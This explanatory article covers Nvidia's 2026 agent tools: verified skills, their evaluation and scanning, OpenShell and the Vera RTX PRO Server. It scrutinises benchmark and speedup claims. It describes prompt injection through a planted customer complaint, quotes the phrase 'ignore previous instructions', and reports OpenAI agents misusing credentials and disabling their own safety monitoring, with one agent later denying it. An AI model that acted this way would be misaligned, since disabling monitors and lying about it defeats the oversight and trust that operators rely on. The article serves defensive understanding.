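# Nvidia's GTC DC 2026 tools for faster and more governable AI agents

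## What Nvidia announced, and why agents need speed and limits

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a task over many steps by choosing and using tools. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose graphics processors run much of the world's AI, announced a group of products for agents at the Washington, D.C., edition of its GTC technology conference. In its release, *NVIDIA and US Technology Leaders Make Agents Faster and Safer*, Nvidia offered industry, the public sector and end users faster tools for agents to work with and more control over what agents may do.

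The announcement has four main pieces. Verified agent skills are folders of instructions, examples and sometimes scripts that an agent loads to learn how to use specialist software, such as Nvidia's CUDA-X libraries for running data analysis and simulation on graphics processors. The Vera RTX PRO Server combines those graphics processors with Vera, a central processor Nvidia designed, to run the tools that agents call. OpenShell is an open-source runtime, the software layer agents run in, and it confines them and checks their requests against rules. Groq 3 LPX is a separate computing platform on which security companies run AI models that classify what an agent reads or does as safe or unsafe.

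The server was new in December, but OpenShell already existed. *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026) reported that buyers can expect the server in the first half of 2027. Three weeks earlier, *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026) had announced that Nvidia was giving OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software for running applications across many machines. End users will get OpenShell in Perplexity's Portable Computer and in Arc, ServiceNow's desktop agent, according to *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026). The US Department of War joined Nvidia, Palantir and the security company CrowdStrike on a conference panel about securing agents, according to EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger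 AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C* (2026).

### One task, step by step

Suppose a retailer's finance director asks an agent why sales fell in October. The agent's language model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look anything up itself. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

The harness first combines its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the director's question into one long text. The model reads this text and produces a tool call, which is a request to run something outside the model. The first call is a database query for October sales by region and product, alongside the figures for the previous October. The harness sends the query to the database and adds the resulting table to the text, and the model reads the whole text again. Most of the fall is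 in garden furniture in two regions, so the second call fetches stock levels and the third fetches price changes. The fourth runs a short program that estimates how much of the fall the price changes can explain. When the model produces an answer instead of another call, the harness passes it to the director.

That short program usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses an agent can reach. On its page for the Vera CPU Rack, Nvidia describes the same loop at data center scale, with models generating code and queries while sandboxes execute them and return data for the next step.

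The harness makes a large difference to what a model can do. *NVIDIA AVO Reaches 100% on ARC-AGI-3* (Nvidia, 2026) gives a baseline of 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and reports that the same model reached 100% as part of AVO, Nvidia's experimental agent system. The harness is also an obvious place to put a check, because every tool call passes through it. But when the agent runs a program, the harness handles only that one call, and the program may then open a hundred files and several network connections that never appear as tool calls. Those have to be checked at a lower level, in the environment where the program runs.

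### Where the time goes

Some of the time goes to the model, which at each step processes all the text accumulated so far. If the opening text has *c* tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and each step adds *r* more, the model's inputs over *n* steps total *nc* + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. A 2,000-token opening text with 1,000 tokens added at each of 20 steps gives 230,000 tokens, against 2,000 for a single question. Software that serves models can store its earlier work on the repeated text, so the computation need not grow in full proportion to the token count. Still, Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in which agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

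The agent also waits for data. In *Scaling Data Processing for Agentic Workloads with NVIDIA Reference Architecture*, Nvidia (2026) says that data work is limited by computation and data movement. Data movement is mostly reading large volumes from storage and shuffling intermediate results between machines. Older company data is often the slowest to reach because businesses move it to cheaper, slower archival storage. The sales question needs this older data to compare sales with previous years.

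Calculation also takes time. In investor material on the Vera processor, Nvidia lists Python programs, sandboxed code, analytics and the logic that coordinates an agent's steps as work for the central processor, and says a faster one can cut the time agents spend waiting. Graphics processors do the heavier arithmetic. This account comes from the company selling the hardware, but the mechanism is sound, because a step that depends on the previous result cannot start until that result arrives.

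How much a faster tool helps depends on its share of the total time. In a hypothetical case, the director's question takes 100 seconds to answer, with 60 for the model, 25 for fetching data and 15 for calculation. Making the calculation ten times as fast reduces the total to 86.5 seconds.

Nvidia also argues for new machines on the grounds that agents can issue up to 100 times as many queries as traditional workflows. The figure appears in a report by the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *輝達強化AI代理人效能與資安發表新伺服器，特定應用效能最高達200倍* (2026), and in 杨's (2026) article for the Chinese technology site DoNews, *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破*. 杨 connects it with the load on companies' existing servers, most of which rely on central processors.

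A large increase is plausible. An analyst with the director's question might run three queries and then think about the results, while an agent can work through every region, product and week. But "up to" gives only a maximum, and neither report describes the workflow used for comparison or how Nvidia counted. Queries also differ greatly in how much computing they require. Three hundred queries that each read a hundredth of a table involve about as much reading as three that each read all of it. The figure is a reason to expect many more requests, but it does not establish how much more computing power an organization needs, whether its present servers would fail under the load, or whether the extra queries lead to better answers.

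### Where harm can enter

The agent can do damage with the same access it needs to answer the question. It needs the sales tables, but if it runs under the director's account, it can probably also open payroll records and draft contracts. It needs credentials, such as a database password or an access key, which it could use for something other than the task. An internet connection lets it look up a competitor's prices, but company data can also leak through that connection.

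A less familiar danger is prompt injection, which hides text in material an agent reads, meant to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. Suppose the agent reads customer complaints to see whether quality explains the fall, and one complaint contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The attack can work because the harness gives the model its instructions and data as one stream of text, and the model can't reliably tell which parts carry authority. In this example, the attack fails if the model ignores the injected instruction, the agent can't read the customer list, or the network blocks the outgoing connection.

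Agents pose more risk when they work longer and more independently. In *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads at Scale*, Nvidia (2026) describes agents that work for hours with access to files, tools and the internet, and that start other agents to help them. In June 2026, Nvidia had already argued that guardrails matter more as agents grow more capable. Nvidia uses this argument to sell products, but there is also evidence for it from other sources.

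In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents that arose during the training and evaluation of unreleased models, including hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In mid-October it disclosed four more cases of its agents misbehaving, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). On 20 October it described agents that had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, one of which later denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). These disclosures come from one developer and give no rate of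 misbehavior for agents in general, but they make it hard for an organization to simply assume that an agent will behave well.

### Four kinds of control

The easiest control is to tell the agent what to do. Instructions can express things that no access rule can, such as a preference for audited figures over provisional ones. Agent skills are mostly instructions of this kind, written to guide the agent in doing a job properly. But an instruction works only as far as the model follows it, and injected text reaches the model by the same route. If a skill contains an instruction to use only the sales tables, the agent still has whatever access it already had to the payroll tables.

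Limits on access remain in force whatever the model produces. An organization writes a policy, a set of machine-readable rules for what a given agent may read, run, contact or use, and other software enforces it. For the director's question, the policy might allow the agent to read the sales, stock and price tables, run programs in a sandbox and contact no outside address. If an injected instruction then directed the agent to send the customer list to an outside address, the agent could neither read the list nor reach the address. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued on 2 December that agents should have only minimum permissions and be monitored continuously, EconoTimes reported.

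Such limits are imprecise, however. An agent with permission to email the director can still send a wrong answer, and a policy narrow enough to rule out every misuse will probably block some of the work too. A policy is also little better than an instruction if the agent can edit it or switch off the program that enforces it. OpenShell therefore manages permissions outside the agent's own environment, according to 自由時報.

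A second AI model, called an agent security model, can assess cases that fixed rules miss by classifying an agent's inputs or actions as safe or unsafe. It might flag the sentence in the complaint before the agent acts on it, or a request for every customer's home address in a task about falling sales. It will also miss some unsafe inputs and actions and flag some safe ones. If a company's agents make 10,000 harmless tool calls a day and the security model wrongly stops one in a hundred, staff face 100 false alarms daily. A half-second check before each of 300 consecutive calls adds two and a half minutes to a task, and a company in a hurry for answers may be tempted to check fewer calls. This delay is the practical reason for running security models on fast hardware.

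A log of each tool call, its result and the rule that allowed it lets an organization find out what happened, repair the damage and tighten the policy, but it can't stop harm as it happens. Someone also has to review the log promptly. OpenAI rated two of the incidents it disclosed in mid-October as critical, yet months had passed before it discovered or disclosed them, Forlini reported. The log also needs to come from software that the agent cannot alter. The agent's own account is a poor substitute, as OpenAI found when an agent that had weakened its monitor denied doing so.

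## Verified skills that teach agents to use Nvidia's software

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, contains a short description of a job and instructions for doing it, in ordinary language. The skill's folder can also hold reference documents and scripts. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, by Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues at Nvidia (2026), explains that any scripts are for steps an agent should not improvise.

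At the start, the agent sees only the descriptions of the installed skills. It opens a skill's instructions when the description seems to fit the task, and opens scripts and references later if it needs them. This keeps the model's input short. In June 2026 K-Dense, a company that builds skills for scientific work, measured the effect with ten of Nvidia's biology skills in *Benchmarking NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit Skills for NIM microservices*. The ten descriptions took up about 768 tokens, and a task that used one skill loaded about 3,645 in total. Pasting in reference documents for all ten tools took about 12,910 tokens on every prompt.

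The finance director's agent could use the cuDF skill in Nvidia's *Skills* catalog for its sales tables. cuDF is an Nvidia library that processes large tables on graphics processors, and the skill gives guidance on joining tables, grouping rows and dealing with missing values. An agent has a reason to open it when grouping 200 million sales records by region, but not when drafting an email to the director.

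Written guidance can help even a very capable model, because it knows common software from thousands of public examples but may have seen few for a specialized library. The clearest case in K-Dense's test was OpenFold2, a model for predicting protein structures that Nvidia hosts online. Requests must go to an address ending in "predict-structure-from-msa-and-template", which is hard to guess. In five runs without the skill, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found the right address twice and completed the task once. With the skill, it found the address all five times.

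Nvidia's engineers wrote in *Dynamo Agent Optimization Skills* (2026) that the best coding agents still need help tuning Dynamo, Nvidia's software for serving AI models. The skills they created start by telling the agent what objective to optimize.

But a skill can't improve the tool it describes. K-Dense found that ProteinMPNN, a model that designs protein sequences, recovered about 40% of the natural sequence whether or not the agent had a skill. The skill only made the agent more likely to send the tool a valid request.

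Nvidia distributes its skills through a public catalog on GitHub, which it updates daily from its product teams' repositories. It also publishes them as plugins for the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and through the skill directories Skills.sh, ClawHub and Hermes Hub. The same skill folder is meant to work in all of these because Nvidia follows an open specification.

### How Nvidia verifies a skill

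In May 2026, Nvidia used "verified" for skills that it had cataloged, scanned, signed and documented, according to *NVIDIA-Verified Agent Skills Provide Capability Governance for AI Agents* (2026). Nvidia had not yet added performance testing, but by August verification also included tests of whether a skill helps.

Nvidia's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes the current process. An author writes a skill with a narrow purpose and explicit permissions, and supplies test tasks. SkillEvaluator, an open-source Nvidia tool, then checks the skill in three stages. Nvidia still labeled the tool experimental in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's SkillEvaluator Tests AI-Agent Skills Across Three Review Stages* (2026).

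Static checks come first. They examine a skill's files, without running an agent, for missing fields, license problems, script errors, personal data and leaked passwords. They include a security scan with SkillSpector, Nvidia's tool for detecting dangerous skills. A skill can fail outright at this stage, and its author has to fix any high-risk finding or record why it is acceptable.

SkillEvaluator next looks for guidance that is repeated within a skill or overlaps with other skills in the catalog. It converts passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the lists. Overlap matters because an agent has to choose between skills from their descriptions. Having too many skills can also make an agent slower and less reliable. When Kevin and colleagues raised the number of skills an agent could see from 1 to 20, the benefit of the right skill held steady, but the average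 task time rose from 258 seconds to 451. With 50 skills, the average was 1,290 seconds and the pass rate was 55%, compared with 72.5% when the agent saw only one.

In the last stage, an agent attempts each test task twice, once with the skill installed and once without it. The two runs use separate sandboxes but the same model, prompt, inputs and grading criteria. In some tasks, the agent should not use the skill. Fixed rules grade part of each run, such as whether the agent read the instructions before acting, and a language model judges the rest.

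Live tests are needed because a skill can score well on a scan without helping agents. Kevin and colleagues compared the scan scores of 62 skills with their measured benefit to agents and found almost no correlation (−0.02 for the structural score and −0.03 for a language model's rating of the text). They also describe a public, non-Nvidia skill for removing secrets from transcripts. It passed all 11 structural checks, but in a live run it left a planted access key in an intermediate file. That was a single run, and nobody had run the security scan on the skill, so it shows only that this kind of failure can get past a structural review.

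A skill can pass Nvidia's evaluation without improving an agent's performance, even though the documentation describes such a skill as not ready for release. A skill earns an overall "PASS" if every category of score passes for at least one supported agent, and Nvidia treats the measured change in performance as diagnostic evidence that can't override that verdict. A team that uses Codex could therefore install a skill that passed only with Claude Code, so it is worth checking the scores for each agent in the published BENCHMARK.md file.

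### What the signature proves

Each verified skill comes with a digital signature and a skill card that records its owner, license, dependencies and known risks. To sign a skill's folder, software computes a fingerprint of each file, a short string that changes if the file does, and signs the fingerprints with Nvidia's private key. The software saves the signature in a separate file, which anyone who downloads the skill can check against Nvidia's public certificate.

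A valid signature is good evidence that the files came from Nvidia and that nobody has altered them since Nvidia signed them. Checking it guards against doctored copies, such as a modified cuDF skill uploaded to a public directory. It doesn't show that the instructions are right or the scripts harmless, because Nvidia could sign a skill that contains a mistake. The signature also can't cover material that a script downloads later. The environment the script runs in, such as OpenShell, has to limit what the script can reach.

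Nvidia's example command for checking a skill also has a gap, because it includes an option to ignore unsigned files. The check should still catch a change to any file Nvidia signed, but it would miss an extra file that someone had added to the folder, and an agent exploring the folder might read it. Organizations that want to rely on the signature should probably leave the option out, after making sure that the only unsigned file is the signature itself.

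### Finding dangerous skills

A skill's author can instruct the agent directly, and any scripts usually run with the agent's permissions. Nvidia's documentation lists 64 patterns in 16 categories that SkillSpector looks for. Many are ordinary software security problems, such as vulnerable dependencies and scripts that collect passwords or send data out. Others are specific to agents, such as hidden instructions, descriptions so broad that agents open the skill for unrelated tasks, and scripts that don't match the skill's stated purpose. The default scan matches fixed patterns, and an optional scan uses a language model to compare a skill's stated intent with its contents.

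Nvidia's *SkillSpector* page cites research in which 26.1% of skills contained vulnerabilities and 5.2% showed "likely malicious intent". The 5.2% matches the share with high-severity findings in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of 31,132 skills from two online marketplaces in December 2025. A high-severity finding doesn't establish malice, since a careless author can also write a script that exposes passwords. The study may also have missed some dangerous skills, because it left out 7,353 whose repositories had disappeared, and marketplaces tend to remove malicious skills when they find them.

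Confirmed malicious skills are much rarer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 among the 98,380 skills searched, or about 0.16%. That is a minimum, because the search would miss a well-hidden attack. The 157 skills contained 632 labeled vulnerabilities, about four each, and 80% of the skills had at least three. Most of these attackers combined several techniques, so a scanner that misses one may still catch another.

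False alarms are the bigger practical problem. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran SkillSpector's static checks on the skills installed at a small company. The scanner cleared 15, marked 23 for caution and advised against installing the other 15, nearly all of them official plugins from software vendors. It flagged one plugin for prompt injection because the plugin quoted "ignore previous instructions" while telling the agent to disregard such text. It flagged another plugin because its test scripts read settings and started other programs, as test scripts normally do.

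The sample was small and leaned toward plugins for building agent tools, which mention commands and attacks more often than most skills. Churchill also didn't use the language-model analysis, which might have recognized the quoted phrase as a defense. But even a much lower error rate would be a burden when so few skills are malicious. Suppose a company scans 10,000 marketplace skills, 16 of them malicious. If the scanner rejects all 16 and also 28% of the harmless ones, as it did in Churchill's sample, staff have more than 2,800 rejections to review, and fewer than one in 170 involves a malicious skill.

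Churchill advises scanning every new skill, reading the findings and never letting the scanner block an installation automatically. That seems right for the static checks, and Nvidia's own process allows for it by letting authors justify a finding. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes Agent, has tested SkillSpector as an optional advisory scan during installation. The scan took about a second and a half per skill, so most of the time goes into reading the findings.

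### The August 2026 benchmark

Nvidia's *Evaluating AI Agent Skill Performance with NVIDIA SkillEvaluator* (2026) reports the first large set of results for the verified skills. The results cover more than 300 skills for over 30 products, as they stood on 12 August. The tests used two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and SkillEvaluator scored each run out of 100 on five dimensions. Nvidia's measure of benefit, Skill Lift, is the score with the skill minus the score without it.

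| Dimension | What it measures | Without skill | With skill | Skill Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the final answer is right | 46 | 87 | +41 |
| Discoverability | Whether the agent opens the skill when relevant, and only then | 42 | 82 | +40 |
| Effectiveness | Whether the agent reaches the goal and follows the expected workflow | 39 | 78 | +39 |
| Efficiency | Whether the agent avoids wasted steps | 43 | 78 | +35 |
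| Security | Whether the agent avoids unsafe operations and leaks | 97 | 98 | +1 |

The average lift over all five dimensions is (41 + 40 + 39 + 35 + 1)/5, or about 31 points. Without security, it is 155/4, or about 39. Security lowers the average because agents already scored 97 on it without any skill, so they could gain at most three points. Nvidia included it mainly to check that installing a skill did no harm. Claude Code gained more than Codex, both over all dimensions (34 points against 29) and without security (42 against 36).

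The lift varied widely by product, from about 2 points to about 46. Skills also don't always save computing. A skill for reducing memory use on Nvidia's small Jetson computers cut the tokens for one task from 617,306 to 142,540, but a skill for installing cuOpt, Nvidia's route-planning software, more than doubled the tokens for another, from 25,227 to 55,582. Each example was a single attempt.

For its main results, Nvidia also ran 85% of the skills only once per task and the rest twice. Agents can act very differently on two runs of the same task, so the score for any one skill is uncertain. The averages are steadier because they combine thousands of runs, although Nvidia gives no confidence intervals for them.

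An agent without the skill can't open it or follow its steps, so it automatically loses points for discoverability and efficiency. Nvidia acknowledges this and recommends correctness and effectiveness as the fair comparisons, but even these seem to favor the runs with the skill. Kevin and colleagues, whose method SkillEvaluator uses, describe a correctness score made up of five yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the agent identified the correct skill, so a run without the skill could lose up to 20 points however good its answer is. Effectiveness partly depends on following the expected workflow, which Kevin and colleagues concede an agent without the skill may be unable to do. The gains of 41 and 39 points therefore probably overstate how much more work the agents got right, though it is hard to tell by how much.

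### Tests written from the skill

SkillEvaluator can generate test tasks by having a language model write four kinds of request based on a skill's SKILL.md file. For a skill that manages code with the program Git, one request names the skill, another describes the need without naming the skill, a third buries the need in other details, and a fourth asks for something the skill shouldn't handle, such as the capital of France. Nvidia encourages skill authors to write their own tasks or correct the generated ones.

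This works well for checking that a skill does its job and that a later edit hasn't broken it, but it is a weak guide to how much the skill will help with an organization's everyday work. Tasks written from the skill will mostly be ones it covers, and the model answer may repeat the method the skill recommends. An agent that solves the problem another way can lose points, a risk Kevin and colleagues mention for one of their measures. Their tool can also revise the tests after a run by adding the agent's steps to the list of expected behavior. If the agent had the skill during that run, the revised tests will favor the skill even more.

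*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) also generates tasks this way and uses a language model as judge, because nobody could write tests by hand for every skill in circulation. The checking of tasks and grades can be improved. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which also builds tasks and grading criteria from skills, reports an independent audit of the quality of both and a measure of how far experts agreed. Kevin and colleagues say that for their live tests they have not yet measured agreement between judges or compared the judge's grades with people's.

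Their own results are more modest than the August figures. Across 947 pairs of runs with 58 skills, from Nvidia's internal repositories and public catalogs, the accuracy score rose from 63 to 78 out of 100 and the score for reaching the goal rose from 47 to 69. The overall score went up in 689 pairs, stayed the same in 171 and fell in 87. In some of the clearer failures, the agent found the skill and then cut its answer short or skipped a check. The skills and harnesses differ from those in August, so the results aren't directly comparable. But accuracy rose 14 points in one Nvidia test and 41 in the other, which is a good reason not to treat either gain as the general effect of a skill.

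### Tests from outside Nvidia

*SkillsBench* (2026) avoids several of these problems. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, and programs rather than language models check the results. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, carefully prepared skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Focused skills with no more than three modules did better than larger ones.

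Skills can raise the average pass rate and still make some tasks worse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, breaks down results from an earlier version of the same benchmark. Skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks, with a drop of 39.3 points in the pass rate on the worst one. This happened where the model already did well and the skill gave it conflicting advice. Moderately detailed skills added 18.8 points, while exhaustive ones took away 2.9, so a product team that pastes its whole manual into a skill may make the agent perform worse.

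In these tests, someone had already chosen a suitable skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tests agents that have to find one themselves, sometimes when no skill closely matches the task. The gains shrank steadily as the conditions became more realistic, and in the hardest cases agents did little better than with no skill. Adapting the skills to the task recovered much of the loss when the original skills were reasonably relevant. This should be less of a problem with Nvidia's catalog when the user already knows which Nvidia product the job needs. A general request such as the finance director's gives the agent less information for choosing a skill.

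K-Dense's test is the most direct outside evidence on Nvidia's skills, although K-Dense has an interest in the result because it includes the skills in its own product. It ran each of ten tasks five times per condition with three Claude models. A run succeeded if the agent reached the right service and produced a valid file. With the skills, the success rate of Opus 4.8, the strongest model, rose from 90% to 96%, a gain small enough to be chance. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 78% to 100%, and Haiku 4.5, the smallest, from 38% to 86%.

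The same pattern appears in Nvidia's own research. When Kevin and colleagues changed the model but kept the Codex harness, GPT-5.5 had a much higher baseline without skills, so the skills added less. Anthropic has also released stronger models than Opus 4.8 since June. Skills that mostly repeat what models can work out will probably lose their value as models improve. Skills that supply an unusual address, or describe a feature too new for the training data, should stay useful for longer.

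Weaker models have the most to gain from skills but are the least likely to open the right one when it applies. Opus opened the right skill for 95% of suitable prompts, Sonnet for 73% and Haiku for 32%. None of them opened a skill for a prompt that didn't need one. A company that pairs a small model with a skill to save money may therefore have to tell the agent explicitly to use the skill.

K-Dense also tested whether skills work better than ordinary documentation. On two hard tasks, agents with the reference documents for all ten tools in their prompt succeeded as often as agents with the skills, but their runs cost 39% to 60% more. The skills had a clearer advantage on a job that chained four tools to screen possible drugs. Sonnet completed it in all five runs with the skills, in three with the documents and in none without help. Opus completed every run in all three conditions.

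### What "60% more accuracy" could mean

In its December release, Nvidia said verified skills help agents perform tasks with "60% more accuracy". 自由時報 pointed out that the release gives no detailed test conditions. Readers would need to know at least the tasks, model, harness and accuracy without skills to interpret the figure.

The starting accuracy matters most, because "60% more" normally describes a relative gain. An agent that gets 50 of 100 tasks right would improve to 80, a gain of 30 percentage points. It couldn't gain 60 points, because that would mean getting 110 of 100 tasks right. For an agent that starts at 20%, a relative gain of 60% leads to 32% accuracy, so it still fails about two tasks in three. A gain of 60 points would bring it to 80%, which would be useful for many jobs.

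The published tests show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Test | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, August, correctness score | 46 | 87 | 41 | 89% |
| Nvidia, August, average of all five scores | 53.4 | 84.6 | 31.2 | 58% |
| Kevin and colleagues, accuracy score | 63.3 | 77.6 | 14.3 | 23% |
| *SkillsBench*, pass rate | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 | 49% |
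| K-Dense, Opus 4.8, success rate | 90 | 96 | 6 | 7% |
| K-Dense, Haiku 4.5, success rate | 38 | 86 | 48 | 126% |

The closest match to 60% is the August average over all five dimensions, which rose by 58%. Nvidia updates its results continuously, so a later version of that average could well have reached 60%. This is a guess, and the match may be a coincidence. If the 60% does come from that average, "accuracy" is the wrong word, because the average also counts security, wasted steps and whether the agent opened the skill.

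Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a relative gain of 60% is possible only from a starting accuracy of 62.5% or lower. The agents in the test must have been failing, or losing marks, on more than a third of the work before they had the skills. A gain that large can't apply to work that agents already do well, where K-Dense found the smallest gain and the earlier *SkillsBench* results included some losses.

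The reported gain was larger for DOCA, Nvidia's software for programming its BlueField DPUs, which are separate processors that handle a server's network traffic. In October the software directory APIs.io reported that Nvidia had measured agents at 19% without DOCA skills and 100% with them (*NVIDIA measures agents at 19 percent on DOCA without skills, and 100 with them*, 2026).

That is a gain of 81 percentage points, or 426% in relative terms. The largest gain for any product in the August benchmark was about 46 points, so Nvidia probably used a different measure or a narrower set of tasks. A gain this large is believable for software with an unfamiliar interface. Opus improved by a similar amount on OpenFold2, from one success in five runs to five, once it had the right address. But a perfect score also means the test was too easy to show where agents with the skill start to fail, which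 a team building on DOCA will want to know.

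## The Vera RTX PRO Server and the claim of 200 times the speed

After the finance director's agent has learned to use cuDF from a skill, it still has to wait while cuDF processes the sales tables. Nvidia designed the Vera RTX PRO Server, a rack server for a company's own data center, to shorten that wait. The server combines four kinds of Nvidia hardware.

Vera is the server's central processor (CPU). It runs the operating system, the sandboxes and any tool that has no version for graphics processors (GPUs). The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs do the heavy arithmetic in simulations and large data queries, and draw the images for design software. A ConnectX-9 network card carries data between the server and other machines. The BlueField-4 DPU takes networking, storage and security work off the Vera CPU, and can run software that monitors agents from outside the main system.

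The server comes in 2U and 4U formats (about 9 and 18 centimeters high), with two or eight GPUs. 杨 reports that it follows MGX, Nvidia's modular server design. According to Martin, RTX PRO servers are air-cooled and need much less power than Nvidia's largest rack systems, so they suit companies with limited space, cooling or electricity. Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo expect to sell the Vera version in the first half of 2027.

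Giga Computing, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, showed one of the first 4U machines at the conference. TechPowerUp's *Giga Computing Unveils New NVIDIA Vera RTX PRO Server at NVIDIA GTC* lists two Vera processors, eight GPUs, up to 3 terabytes of memory and four 3,200-watt power supplies. Giga Computing says each GPU offers twice the value for money of one in a two-GPU server, because more GPUs share the cost of the memory and other parts. A company saves money this way only if it has enough work for all eight GPUs. The specification lists a BlueField-3 DPU, which is the previous generation, so buyers who want the newer one would need to check the exact model.

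### Why only some tools get much faster

A CPU has dozens of powerful cores, each good at working through a long series of different instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same operation to many pieces of data at once. Adding up 200 million sales by region suits a GPU because each core can total a small share of the records before the program combines the results. Simulating the airflow over a car also suits a GPU, because the program divides the air into millions of cells and updates each one from its neighbors at every time step.

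One tool that gains in this way is Sirius, which runs DuckDB database queries on GPUs. Nvidia describes it as a drop-in addition built on CUDA-X libraries and says it achieved record results on ClickBench, a common test of analytical databases. An agent that already writes DuckDB queries could therefore benefit without learning a new query language.

Many other tool calls gain little from a GPU. In a technical post on Vera, Nvidia gives the example of an agent that compiles and runs a small C program. Each step in compiling depends on the one before, so thousands of extra cores would mostly sit idle. The same is true of a short script that opens a few files. When an agent fetches a web page, it mostly waits for a remote server to respond.

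Copying data to the GPU can also cancel much of the speedup. Suppose a calculation takes 10 seconds on a CPU and 0.05 seconds on a GPU, which is 200 times as fast, but copying the data takes 1 second. The whole call then takes 1.05 seconds, only about 9.5 times as fast as on the CPU. If the calculation took half a second on the CPU, using the GPU would make the call slower. A program can avoid repeated copying by keeping the data in the GPU's memory between queries, if it fits.

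The tool must also have a GPU version, and even some scientific simulations don't. In November 2026 Nvidia announced a rack of 192 Vera processors for climate modeling, molecular dynamics and other "unaccelerated" scientific work. DKRZ, the German climate computing center, has chosen Vera for its next supercomputer. An agent that calls such a program would benefit from a faster CPU, but the GPUs in a Vera RTX PRO Server wouldn't help.

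### What the 200 times compares

In its December release, Nvidia compares the new server with x86 servers that have no GPU, on tools that use CUDA-X, so the result mainly measures what GPUs add to software written for them. The figure of 200 times is also a maximum, and 杨 points out that agent tasks outside these applications won't get the same gain.

The press coverage lists areas where the figure applies, including simulation, design, data analysis, engineering and scientific computing. But neither 自由時報 nor Martin identifies the program, the dataset, the x86 processor or the number of GPUs behind it. A buyer of the two-GPU model needs to know the number of GPUs. If the test used eight and the work divided evenly, each GPU did the work of 25 x86 servers, compared with 100 if the test used two. Either is believable for a calculation that suits GPUs very well.

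The more useful comparison for many companies would be with the RTX PRO servers that Nvidia's partners have sold since 2025, which contain Intel or AMD processors. Martin noted that Nvidia's public materials didn't address this comparison. Suppose an Intel server with the same GPUs were 160 times as fast as the server without GPUs. Replacing the Intel processor with Vera would then multiply the speed by only 1.25. That factor could be close to 1 for a simulation that runs almost entirely on GPUs, and larger for a job that keeps switching between GPU and CPU.

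A server with eight GPUs also costs far more than one with none. If it cost ten times as much and the company kept it busy, a tool that ran 200 times as fast would do 20 times as much work per dollar, while a tool that ran only five times as fast would do half as much.

### From a faster tool to a faster task

Even if a tool really does run 200 times as fast, the agent's whole task won't. Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate the overall effect:

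S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here *f* is the share of the task's original time spent in the accelerated tools, *s* is how many times faster those tools become, and *S* is how many times faster the whole task becomes. The remaining share, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before and includes the time the model spends reading and producing text.

| Share of time in accelerated tools | Whole task, tools 10 times as fast | Whole task, tools 200 times as fast | Limit, tools take no time |
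|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.16 times | 1.18 times | 1.18 times |
| 40% | 1.56 times | 1.66 times | 1.67 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.9 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 18.3 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 66.9 times | 100 times |

In the earlier example, fetching data took 25 of the 100 seconds and calculation took 15. If both became 200 times as fast, those 40 seconds would shrink to 0.2 and the director would have an answer after about 60 seconds. But if the agent spends most of the 25 seconds waiting for old sales records from slow storage, a GPU will barely shorten that time. If only the calculation speeds up, the answer takes about 85 seconds.

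For a task like this one, it hardly matters whether the true figure is 200 or 10. Tools 10 times as fast would bring the total down to 64 seconds in the better case. The difference matters when the tool takes up nearly all the time. Suppose an engineer's agent needs 100 minutes to test a design and spends 95 of them on a simulation. At 200 times the speed, the simulation takes less than half a minute and the whole task takes about five and a half minutes, 18 times as fast as before. For that same speedup in tools to make a task 100 times as fast overall, the task would have to spend 99.5% of its original time in them.

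The formula assumes that the agent does the same work as before. The engineer may prefer to have it try 18 designs in the original 100 minutes, which could be more useful than getting one answer early.

Companies will have to measure *f* from their own logs because it varies so much between tasks. In a study of 163,594 agent sessions, Nvidia found that more than 97% had a unique pattern of steps. Most sessions were long chains of steps, each starting only after the previous one finished, with occasional bursts of parallel work. In one 33-minute session with the coding tool Claude Code, the main agent spent most of the time on such a chain.

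### Tests of the Vera processor

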